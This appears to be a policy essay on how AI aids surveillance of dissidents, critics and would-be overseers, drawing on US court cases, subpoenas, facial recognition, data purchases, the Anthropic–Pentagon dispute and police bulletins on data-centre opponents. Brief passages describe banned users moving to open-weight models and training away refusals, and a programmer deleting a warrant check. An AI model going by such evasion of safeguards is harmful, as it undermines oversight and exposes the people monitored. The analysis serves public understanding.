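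AI companies looking for users who work for repressive services have the same problem as police searching for rare opponents, because even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's 100 million users work for such services. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would produce 900 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 8 percent of its alerts would be correct. The company would need people to check the alerts, and they would have to read many innocent customers' conversations.

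### What a ban can stop

Anthropic banned the accounts in every surveillance case it described. A ban cuts off the user's access to the model, which runs on the company's computers, but does not affect anything the user has already made. The consultant used Claude to write the software for the Malian platform, which runs in Mali on models installed there. The consultant lost Claude's help with programming when Anthropic closed the account, but the intelligence service kept the platform.

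A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model, whose developer can't see the requests or cut off access. The model may still refuse some tasks, but a competent team can train it not to and try as often as it likes without anyone noticing. Klein told Axios that Anthropic has seen users move to such models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. The user who failed to get ChatGPT's help with a campaign against Takaichi came back about two weeks later with a report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

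Keeping the newest models away from such users would not have prevented these cases. All the surveillance work Anthropic found involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more powerful Fable and Mythos models. Compiling files, translating chats and writing database software do not require the best model available, and open-weight models keep improving.

Bans still have some effect. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and several of the Chinese users hid their location to reach it, although Chinese open-weight models were free to download. They evidently thought Claude was better or more convenient, so losing it slows their work and lowers its quality. A ban also gives investigators a reason to share their findings with other companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI cannot see the work of a security service that moves it to models on its own computers. If many services do this, the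 companies' reports could show fewer cases while the surveillance continues.

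## Monitoring of protesters and critics in democracies today

Most of the surveillance cases that AI companies have published concern China, Iran and Mali. Much of the evidence about democracies comes from courts, where officials have to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The best-documented recent cases are in the United States, where judges have ruled that the government unlawfully punished foreign students for their political views. None of those rulings settles how much AI contributed.

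Three questions help to compare such cases. Did the authorities already suspect the person of a crime? Did AI pick the person out, or did it only help an officer who had already chosen them? Could the person contest what happened? If police already have a suspect and a court can check what they do, their use of such software is ordinary detective work.

| Case | Already suspected of a crime? | What AI did | Chance to contest it | Strength of the evidence |
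|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students arrested over Gaza protests, US | Mostly not | Nothing shown, analysts worked through lists | In court, after arrest | Court findings, under appeal |
| AI review of visa holders' posts, US | No | Reportedly flags people | Very little | Officials' statements, allegations in a lawsuit |
| Subpoenas to name critics of immigration enforcement, US | Disputed | Nothing shown | Yes, if they find out | Subpoenas confirmed, motive disputed |
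| Face scans of protesters, US | Varies | Identifies a person in front of an officer | Very little | Government records |
| Budapest Pride, Hungary | Only of attending | Would have identified marchers | Yes, by appealing a fine | Law passed, no fines for marchers |
| Student protesters, India | Unclear | Reportedly identifies faces | Unclear | Report by an advocacy group |

### Foreign students and "Catch and Revoke"

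In January 2025 President Donald Trump signed two executive orders, one aimed partly at foreigners with "hostile attitudes" towards the United States and the other at antisemitism. A month later the State Department sent its embassies and consulates instructions titled "Catch and Revoke". Officers were to monitor visa holders more closely and generally cancel the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. Officials said the effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts to find apparent support for Hamas, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

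The fullest account of how the government chose people to arrest comes from a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2025), after a nine-day trial in a case brought by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). The government started with lists of names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles more than 5,000 people it accuses of hatred towards the United States, Israel or Jews. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials told the agency's analysts to go through all the profiles.

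Peter Hatch, who led the analysts, testified that a small team would have needed six months. He therefore borrowed staff from units that worked on terrorism, foreign spies and cybercrime. They wrote reports on about 200 people, or 4 percent of the names.

The reports then passed through several officials, but few checked the evidence. According to AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026), which draws on the trial record, Andre Watson of ICE approved every referral he received and sent each to the State Department. John Armstrong, the senior official who reviewed them there, had no guidance on what counted as antisemitism and decided for himself.

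One of the 200 was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an opinion article criticising her university's president. The memo recommending that Armstrong cancel her visa acknowledged that he had no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported terrorism. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved it. Öztürk spent about six weeks in detention before a judge ordered her release. Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University, was held for more than three months.

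The court examined five cases in detail and found that the government had targeted all five people for lawful speech and association. One of them, Yunseo Chung, faced minor charges, including trespass, from a demonstration the day before ICE wrote its report on her.

The judge concluded that officials meant "to target a few for speaking out" and so frighten others into silence. Targeting Öztürk was probably a more effective deterrent than Saudi Arabia's arrests of famous critics, because many foreign students could identify with her.

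The government argued that the arrests concerned who may be a guest in the country and had nothing to do with free speech. Secretary of State Marco Rubio relied on a law that permits deporting foreigners whose presence could have serious consequences for foreign policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*.

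The courts have so far mostly rejected this argument. In January 2026 the Massachusetts judge declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. The government has appealed, and the appeals court suspended one part of his order, a measure to help the AAUP's members challenge changes to their immigration status, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the association. In August a second judge held in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026) that the government may not cancel visas or deport people for protected speech.

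### What AI added

According to the court, the names of those arrested came from a website, and people read the files. The evidence that AI also searches for people nobody has named is weaker. The State Department would not comment on its use of AI when the programme became public. Three trade unions, led by the United Auto Workers (UAW), have sued over the programme, alleging in their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) that the government uses automated tools to search for disfavoured opinions among all 55 million people who hold American visas.

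Hatch's testimony shows why officials would want such tools. A team that takes six months to review 5,000 names would need 150 years to review the country's estimated 1.5 million foreign students, and 5,500 years to review every visa holder. Software could do the first review in days. But if it wrongly flagged one student in 100, it would produce 15,000 false alerts, and officials who approved every referral would be unlikely to catch them.

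Some screening of social media posts is official policy. In June 2025 the US State Department extended mandatory checks to everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and in December to skilled workers and their families. The checks apply to people the government already knows from their applications, whether or not it suspects them of anything.

Amnesty International has tried to identify the software behind "Catch and Revoke", naming Babel Street's social media search tool, Babel X, and ImmigrationOS, which the data company Palantir built for ICE. Its strongest evidence is that the tools could do the job. In a letter to Babel Street, Amnesty International (2025) wrote that Babel X's capabilities matched descriptions of the programme. Its research summary refers to a "high risk" that officials would use the tools this way, while its press release makes the stronger claim that they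 play a "key role" in identifying people. Palantir denies that its product powers the programme, according to Particle.news' *Amnesty International Accuses U.S. of Using AI to Monitor Migrants*. Amnesty's documents show what the government could do with software it had bought, but not that the software chose any particular student.

The unions' case may produce better evidence. On 1 October 2026 a judge in New York refused to dismiss it, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The judge ruled only that the unions were entitled to sue and that the court could hear the case. The unions still have to prove that the programme works as they describe.

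They also allege that members have deleted accounts, avoided protests and left union positions, and that some American citizens have stopped posting to protect foreign relatives. If so, the programme deters people whether or not its software works well. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff. In this case, officials themselves told reporters about the AI.

Visa holders flagged by software have little chance to object. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, does not tell people when it has used AI on them and offers no meaningful way to challenge its use, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*.

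### Unmasking critics of immigration enforcement

The government has also tried to learn the names of people, including American citizens, who criticise ICE anonymously. It has mostly used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without asking a judge. In early 2026 *The New York Times* reported that DHS had sent hundreds of them to Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord within a few months. The companies confirmed such reports to Military.com for *DHS Collecting Big Tech Users' Personal Data, Issuing Subpoenas For ICE-Related Criticism* (2026). ICE had already sent nearly 500 subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, according to *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Some of those may not have concerned critics.

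Users can contest a subpoena if the company warns them in time. One user who did so in California told the court that DHS had not assured him that it wouldn't make other demands or investigate him later. His lawyers knew of four similar cases, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*. DHS has withdrawn some subpoenas after users went to court, which can end a case before a judge rules on whether the demand was lawful.

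Federal prosecutors have since turned to grand juries, which work in secret, and have issued at least 35 subpoenas to platforms including Bluesky, X and Meta as part of "Investigation 18", according to *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026). On 16 November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of four anonymous users, arguing that the investigation is retaliation for political speech. DHS called the allegation that it suppresses free speech "categorically FALSE" and said that ICE investigates credible threats against its staff.

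The subpoenas are well documented, but their purpose is still disputed. Threatening an officer is a crime, and prosecutors may have evidence they cannot publish. If the four users only criticised ICE, as they say, the government is using criminal procedure to identify people it does not suspect of any crime.

None of this required AI. But an AI agent like the one Lermen and colleagues tested could search for the person behind an account without asking the platform for anything, so no company could warn the user and no judge would review the search. There is no public evidence that DHS identifies critics this way.

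### Cameras at demonstrations

On the street, US immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to compare a person's face or fingerprint with government records. Its official purpose is to check identities. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) describes agents using it on suspected undocumented immigrants and on American protesters. Agents, rather than AI, choose whom to scan, but the app can identify an unknown protester from one photograph.

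The size of the database makes mistakes more likely. If the software wrongly matched one stored image in a million, a search of 1.2 billion images would return about 1,200 wrong ones. The software can rank the closest match first, but that match will be wrong if the person being sought is not in the database.

It is unclear what happens to the scans. After a video showed an ICE agent telling someone that they would go into a "little database", ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told a House committee that no database tracked American citizens. Rep. Dan Goldman's office (2026) quotes the denial in a letter demanding more information. The two statements conflict, though the agent may have been bluffing.

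In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, allowed police to ban events such as Budapest Pride and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. The government said it was protecting children. Marchers risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

Under this law, attending a peaceful march was itself an offence, so everyone there was technically a suspect. Requiring police to suspect someone of an offence protects nobody if the government can make ordinary political activity an offence. On 28 June at least 100,000 people marched, by the organisers' estimate, and the police later announced that they would not fine participants. The threat of being identified failed to keep people at home, perhaps because a crowd that large made each person's risk look small. Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election.

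Indian officials used facial recognition to track student protesters in 2026, according to *AI for Individual Rights*, a newsletter from the Human Rights Foundation, an American advocacy group. The newsletter does not report how many students police identified, what they were suspected of or what happened to them. Indian police had previously used the technology to identify suspects in violent crimes. In March 2020 the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that it had helped to identify more than 1,100 people involved in riots in Delhi, using photographs from driving licences and voter records.

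Police in the Indian state of Gujarat want to link 80,000 cameras run by different departments. They have invited students and companies to build software that scans live video, recognises suspicious behaviour and compares faces with watch lists. Face matching finds people the police already know, but software that flags suspicious behaviour would also pick out people they don't. India's 2023 data protection law allows the government to exempt its own agencies, and an exemption would make both uses hard to contest.

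### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the government to get a warrant, based on evidence of a crime, before it searches someone's private affairs. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police usually need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But much the same information is for sale, because many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising firms, and data brokers collect and resell them. Government lawyers have argued that buying this data is not a search, because other customers can buy it too.

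An agency could use phone location data to identify people who attended a demonstration without first suspecting any of them. The records list an advertising number for each phone instead of a name, but a phone usually spends the night at its owner's home, and the agency can look up who lives at that address. To get a warrant, police would have to convince a judge that they had evidence against someone. They need no such evidence to buy the data, and the people in the records never find out.

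AI makes such searches practical for thousands of people at once. The unions suing over visa surveillance cite a document in which ICE justified buying tools from the company Penlink. ICE wrote that the data might exist online, but finding patterns and linking people would not be feasible with manual searches alone.

According to a senators' letter published by Sen. Tim Kaine's office, ICE asked companies in January 2026 what advertising data they could supply, and had also sought 30 contractors to build profiles from social media and commercial databases. The contractors were meant to help the division that arrests and deports people, so the government's stated purpose was immigration enforcement, but the same data could also be used to monitor critics.

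In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have limited government purchases of personal data, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. Supporters tried again in 2026, when Section 702, a major foreign surveillance law, was due to expire in April. Congress extended the law for short periods that month without requiring warrants for purchased data. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict its own police from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

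Splitting the work between brokers, contractors and agencies also makes it hard to know who is responsible. Sania and colleagues found that such fragmented systems can escape oversight just as centrally controlled ones do, because no single organisation is responsible for the whole system.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The gap in the law on purchased data was central to a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted the right to use them for all lawful purposes.

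Pentagon officials said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, that they had no interest in it, and that a private supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. Dario Amodei replied that some forms of it were legal. He wrote that the government could buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could now combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a vast scale.

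Both sides had a reasonable point. Elected governments normally answer to legislatures and courts, not suppliers, and a company that can forbid one use could forbid others for worse reasons. But Congress had not settled the question of purchased data, so a promise to obey the law would not have prevented what Amodei feared.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, but Anthropic did not give way. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case, so the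 Pentagon could continue to exclude Anthropic.

Other companies accepted broader terms. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Critics pointed out that its surveillance limits relied largely on existing law. A few days later, OpenAI said it had added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change to use OpenAI's systems. Google reportedly signed an agreement in April that covered any lawful government purpose. The agreement included a statement that Google's AI was not intended for mass domestic surveillance, but it gave Google no right to veto the government's decisions.

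OpenAI's clause addresses the problem Amodei raised more directly than a general promise to obey the law would. Its weak point is the word "intentional", since an agency could collect Americans' data while looking for foreigners and then say it had not set out to monitor Americans. Whether anyone would notice depends on how much OpenAI's staff can see of work on classified systems. The people whose data is collected have no contract with OpenAI and cannot enforce the clause.

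## What this means for democratic oversight of AI

Democratic oversight of AI means the ability of legislatures, courts, journalists, researchers, insiders and the public to examine and limit how companies and governments build and use AI. Oversight nearly always starts with a few people, and larger institutions join later. Burglars, for example, exposed COINTELPRO before senators investigated it. The clause against domestic surveillance in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement matters only if somebody can find out when officials break it, and that person is likely to be an engineer who notices something odd, a reporter who obtains a document or a lawyer who sues for one.

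When oversight is just beginning, overseers are in much the same position as emerging dissidents. They are few, they talk to each other in private, and most people have never heard of their complaint. The organisations they want to examine have a motive to stop them, and can build or buy tools that collect and analyse what people write. Stopping them early takes little effort, because one frightened employee may be the only person with both the evidence and the courage to publish it. If the organisation succeeds, there is no scandal, and the public has no reason to suspect that anything was suppressed.

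This could happen without a dictator. A company protecting a business deal might do it, or a police department worried about vandalism.

### Who is easiest to find

An insider who leaks is much easier to find than a dissident in a whole population. Suppose 200 employees opened a confidential document and one of them gave it to a reporter. Suppose also that monitoring software has a 90 percent chance of flagging the leaker and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag about 11 people, and investigators could question them all within days. In a country of 10 million, the same software would flag about half a million. The rare-event problem therefore gives an insider little protection, because the record of who opened the file has already narrowed the search.

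Reporters and researchers sign their work, so they need to hide their sources rather than their identities. Local campaigners hide even less, since they speak at council meetings and collect signatures. Nobody needs AI to identify them, but software could make it easy to keep a file on each one.

AI companies also hold a kind of record that no police force had in the past, because a critic who asks a chatbot to edit a complaint about its developer gives that developer the draft. In March 2026 a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over sets of 78 million and 10 million chat logs, with users' identities removed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows such cases. There is no public evidence that any AI company has searched its logs for critics.

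### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI was trying to restructure itself so that its nonprofit parent would have less control. Elon Musk, one of its founders, was suing to stop this, and several small organisations campaigned against it. As part of the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

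One recipient was Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Johnston's roommate told him on 19 August that a man was at their door with legal documents. Another recipient was Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group with three full-time staff. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena at dinner time. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, a California bill that set transparency rules for large AI developers and protected whistleblowers.

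The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced OpenAI's demands to Encode in *OpenAI #15*. Five of the nine requests concerned possible links with Musk and others, such as Meta, and a sixth concerned bids to buy OpenAI. The other three were much broader, covering all of Encode's funders, all its documents about how OpenAI is governed, and all its documents and communications about SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI had asked for private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said the demand to him amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

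Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine step. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding Encode's work. Kwon said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, described the aim as "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", according to The Decoder.

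Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with several of the groups, rejected this explanation. Encode was not a party to the case, and its brief already included information about its funding. Three other groups that received subpoenas had filed no brief. Page wrote that the groups had their criticism of the restructuring in common.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about Musk, and the public benefits from knowing who pays for advocacy. But the request about Musk's donations would have served both purposes, so neither explains why OpenAI also demanded everything about SB 53. OpenAI's motive is still disputed. The journalist Timothy Lee thought the company might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. An OpenAI employee who had spoken to Encode in confidence would have been at risk whatever the motive.

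The subpoenas did not stop the campaign. Encode's lawyers refused to hand over private communications, OpenAI never replied to their objection, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. But Calvin kept quiet about most of the demands until the bill was signed, to avoid distracting from it, and called the episode the most stressful period of his working life.

None of this required AI. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond worried about what comes next, because OpenAI will soon have many AI agents that can do legal work. A company with such agents could send a hundred of these demands almost as easily as seven. AI could help a small group draft its replies, but somebody would still have to search the group's messages and decide what to withhold.

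### Employees who speak out

OpenAI had earlier asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their shares in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, made this public in 2024. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released former employees from the agreements.

In the threshold model, Kokotajlo is the person who protests alone. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Six signed anonymously. Lermen and colleagues' experiments suggest that staying anonymous will be harder, especially for researchers who have long written publicly on distinctive subjects.

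Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the subpoenas in public, and wrote that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". He praised Kokotajlo and warned that misuse of power often grows out of small, borderline choices that nobody challenges. His post is good evidence that employees could still object openly, and that a senior one considered it risky.

### Police files on opponents of data centres

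Police in the United States have monitored people who oppose AI data centres. The clearest case is a December 2025 bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre within the Philadelphia police. Fusion centres are offices, set up after the September 2001 attacks, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. The Center's analysts wrote that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres.

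Sledge and Biddle (2026) published the bulletin in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. In it, analysts quoted an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but also a Facebook meme and references to a war on thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. They treated "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US Constitution protects, as a possible sign of violent extremism. They also named three planned data centres in the region as possible protest sites.

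The analysts had only "medium confidence" in the threat and no specific information about plans to attack any site in the area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's June 2026 article on the bulletin. A police spokesperson said such reports alert officers to possible threats and do not treat lawful speech as a crime. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, replied that police have for decades labelled legitimate dissent as suspicious.

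Philadelphia was not alone. In May 2026 Wired's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished files on anti-tech extremism from DHS, the FBI and fusion centres. The files followed a presidential memorandum that told the Justice Department to target people with anti-American views. New York's intelligence and counterterrorism bureau predicted that AI might cause large protests over the next five years, which could turn into "anti-tech violent extremist activity". Wired found no anti-tech category in any extremism guide that DHS or the FBI has published.

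Police have watched opponents of automated surveillance in a similar way. Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates, and police and private customers use them in more than 6,000 American cities. For *Cops Warned to Look for ‘Suspicious Behavior’ From People Opposing Flock*, Koebler (2026) obtained a July bulletin about council meetings on the cameras from a fusion centre in Orange County, California. The centre's analysts had found no specific and credible threat, but they asked police to look out for signs such as "unusual questions or behavior" and counted a large turnout and the presence of journalists among the possible risks to public safety. They also noted that the Los Angeles police's decision to end their Flock contract might encourage campaigners elsewhere.

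Koebler also reports arrests at meetings about Flock and data centres, some for swearing or small breaches of procedure. There is no public evidence that a bulletin led to any of these arrests. But an officer who has read that campaigners may be extremists will probably be quicker to remove one who talks past the time limit.

AI does not seem to have done the Philadelphia analysts' work, which relied on news articles, a journal article and DHS reports on public sources. Software could extend that work from a few quoted posts to everyone in the region who had written against a data centre.

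AI companies may soon have a larger part in identifying dissidents. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that industry groups have lobbied for months to let AI firms and federal police exchange more information about Americans, and that they want the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure. Companies have good reason to talk to the police when people threaten to burn their buildings, but the danger is that they would also help decide which critics count as threats.

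The monitoring did not defeat the campaigns. CNBC counted 41 measures on data centres on local ballots in ten states in November 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Most campaigners worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, but they also gained some control over how fast AI companies can build. Nobody knows how many people stayed away from meetings for fear that police might record their names.

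### Schneier's argument about social progress

In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney imagine systems that notice every small offence, record it under the person's name and impose a fine at once. They worry that people would stop experimenting with ways of living that society does not yet accept, and they think a count of arrests would miss this damage.

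Schneier and Penney's main examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Both were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Over decades, many people came to see them as moral while they were still illegal, and the law changed afterwards. This required some people to break the law and let others see that the results were harmless. Schneier and Penney argue that if surveillance prevents people from doing this, neither public opinion nor the law will change.

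The gay rights movement grew while police were raiding bars, but the police caught only a small share of the people involved. Someone who breaks a rule 100 times, with a one in 1,000 chance of detection each time, has about a 10 percent chance of ever being caught. If the chance each time rises to one in 20, the overall chance is more than 99 percent. Social change could survive the first level of enforcement much more easily than the second.

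Full enforcement might also end an unpopular law sooner, because police would fine judges and legislators along with everyone else who broke it. But this depends on officials treating everyone alike. In Pasco County, deputies fined families on their list for overgrown grass. A system that recorded everybody's small offences would give officials a pretext to punish almost any critic.

The argument applies to oversight because some oversight has depended on illegal acts. The people who took the COINTELPRO files in 1971 burgled an FBI office, and the FBI never identified them. Today investigators could check which phones had been near the office and which cars had passed a licence plate camera. Few people would want the law to permit burglary, but perfect enforcement then might have kept the programme secret for much longer.

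Schneier and Penney do not measure how strong these effects are, and other evidence is mixed. Saudi critics who stayed free kept writing after the government arrested others, and Chen and Zhan found that the effect of surveillance on behaviour fades. Progress therefore seems more likely to become slower and more cautious than to become impossible, and the people with most to fear from exposure would probably lose the most.

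### Reasons to think oversight can survive

American courts, elections and newspapers still limit what governments and AI companies can do. Judges ruled for the foreign students the government had arrested, and one ordered OpenAI to produce the private journal of its president, Greg Brockman. Koebler obtained the Orange County bulletin through a public records request. Court filings made public the allegation that DHS officers went undercover at community meetings in Minnesota and compiled files on people at a church gathering, according to *Churches, libraries and breweries* (Anderson, 2026).

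These institutions can be slow, however. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in late 2023 for using its articles without permission. In July 2026 the newspaper and 16 other media organisations were still accusing OpenAI of withholding evidence, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026). Large publishers can afford a lawsuit that long, but a group with three employees may not. Courts and newspapers also need somebody to bring them a case. Their successes are good evidence that they can protect people who come forward, but little evidence that they can protect people who are too frightened to do so.

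AI can also help watchdogs. At three minutes a page, a reporter would need 50 hours to read the files that Wired obtained, while a language model could produce a first summary in minutes. Residents could use the same software to look for odd patterns in years of police search records. But a newspaper can analyze only what somebody has released or leaked, while a police force can analyze everything it holds.

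Some monitoring also has a good purpose. The files on anti-technology extremism cover a group linked to murders as well as residents at town hall meetings, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*. Koebler (2026), in *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*, reports that fusion centres have found people discussing how to destroy Flock cameras. Police who ignored a credible plan for arson would be failing at their job. That duty justifies investigating a person who makes a threat, but not treating a crowded council meeting as a warning sign when analysts have found no threat.

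### Which step each safeguard blocks

The main proposals for protecting overseers act on different steps of early identification, so one cannot easily replace another.

| Safeguard | Step it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on joining databases | Collecting | Agencies share copies informally |
| Warrants for AI analysis | Reading and judging | Hard to enforce without records of use |
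| Search logs open to outside auditors | Keeping agents within the law | Officers give vague reasons |
| Whistleblower law | Keeping agents within the law | Covers few people and subjects |
| Company usage rules | Reading and judging | Customers can switch to another model |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Judging and acting | Much harmful monitoring is legal |

Limits on joining databases protect people whom nobody has noticed yet, because a licence plate record reveals little until somebody combines it with a list of who attended a meeting. These limits are hard to maintain because data moves easily between agencies. *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the federal government built a huge database of licence plate records through a programme against drug trafficking. Sania and colleagues found that informal sharing also lets federal agencies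 get around state laws on such data. A town can cancel its contract, as Excelsior Springs in Missouri voted to do in 2026, but that does not remove copies that other agencies already have.

**Warrants for AI analysis.** American police can generally analyse private information without a warrant if they hold it lawfully. A new rule could require a warrant before software infers someone's politics or maps their contacts. Because a warrant needs evidence about a particular person or place, police could not get one to rank all of a city's residents by how likely they are to protest. The rule would in effect ban mass screening, and it would also cover purchased data. But agencies could break the rule without anyone noticing, and a programmer can delete a warrant check from the software, as the consultant in Mali did.

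**Logs open to outside auditors.** Audits of Flock searches led to criminal charges against three officers in 2026, according to *ACLU warns ICE could target activists* (2026), from the surveillance newsletter Crow's Nest. One former lieutenant faced charges over 222 unauthorised searches. But Sania and colleagues found that officers often give reasons too vague for an auditor to tell whether a search was proper. Logs are therefore more useful for catching an officer who acts alone than a department that has decided to watch campaigners. Software that screens everyone continuously makes no individual searches for an auditor to question, so its logs would have to record every alert and the rule that triggered it.

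Audits work best when somebody can act on them. When Amsterdam tested software to detect welfare fraud, the developers found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others. City officials abandoned the software after a series of bias audits. Of the six systems Sania and colleagues studied, it was the only one officials had formally dismantled.

SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI developers in California since January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself, to a manager, the state attorney general or federal authorities. Developers may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause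 over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident.

An engineer who discovered that a police customer was using a model to list peaceful protesters would usually fall outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law could help if the engineer reasonably believed the practice was illegal and reported it to the authorities, but much of this monitoring may be legal. Neither law gives general protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which also cover reports of breaches of its AI Act, protect public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. They do not override national rules on classified information, so they would do little for someone inside an intelligence service.

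**Company usage rules.** A developer can forbid customers to use its models for mass surveillance, and can enforce this where it sees their requests. But the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that a government may punish a company for insisting on such rules. A customer can also turn to an open-weight model instead. Usage rules also apply only to customers, so they would not stop a company from using its own models to study its critics.

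**Models that refuse unlawful orders.** Police analysts can refuse orders they object to, and that protection would be lost if AI did their work. Developers could restore part of it by training models to refuse illegal requests. But noting who spoke at a public council meeting is generally legal in the United States, so such a model would do it, while a human analyst might refuse. If developers told models to refuse lawful orders that seemed wrong, a private company would be setting limits on elected governments. Models can also miss the purpose of a task, as ChatGPT did when it helped with surveillance requests that looked like ordinary engineering.

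Warrants for analysis and limits on databases would do the most to prevent early identification, because they apply before anyone has a list of names. Both depend on logs and protected insiders to expose violations. None of the six safeguards does much to constrain the decision to open a file. The attorney general's 1976 guidelines for the FBI, issued after COINTELPRO, addressed that decision. If a similar rule had required fusion centres to have evidence of a planned crime before writing about a political campaign, the Orange County analysts would have had no grounds for their bulletin.
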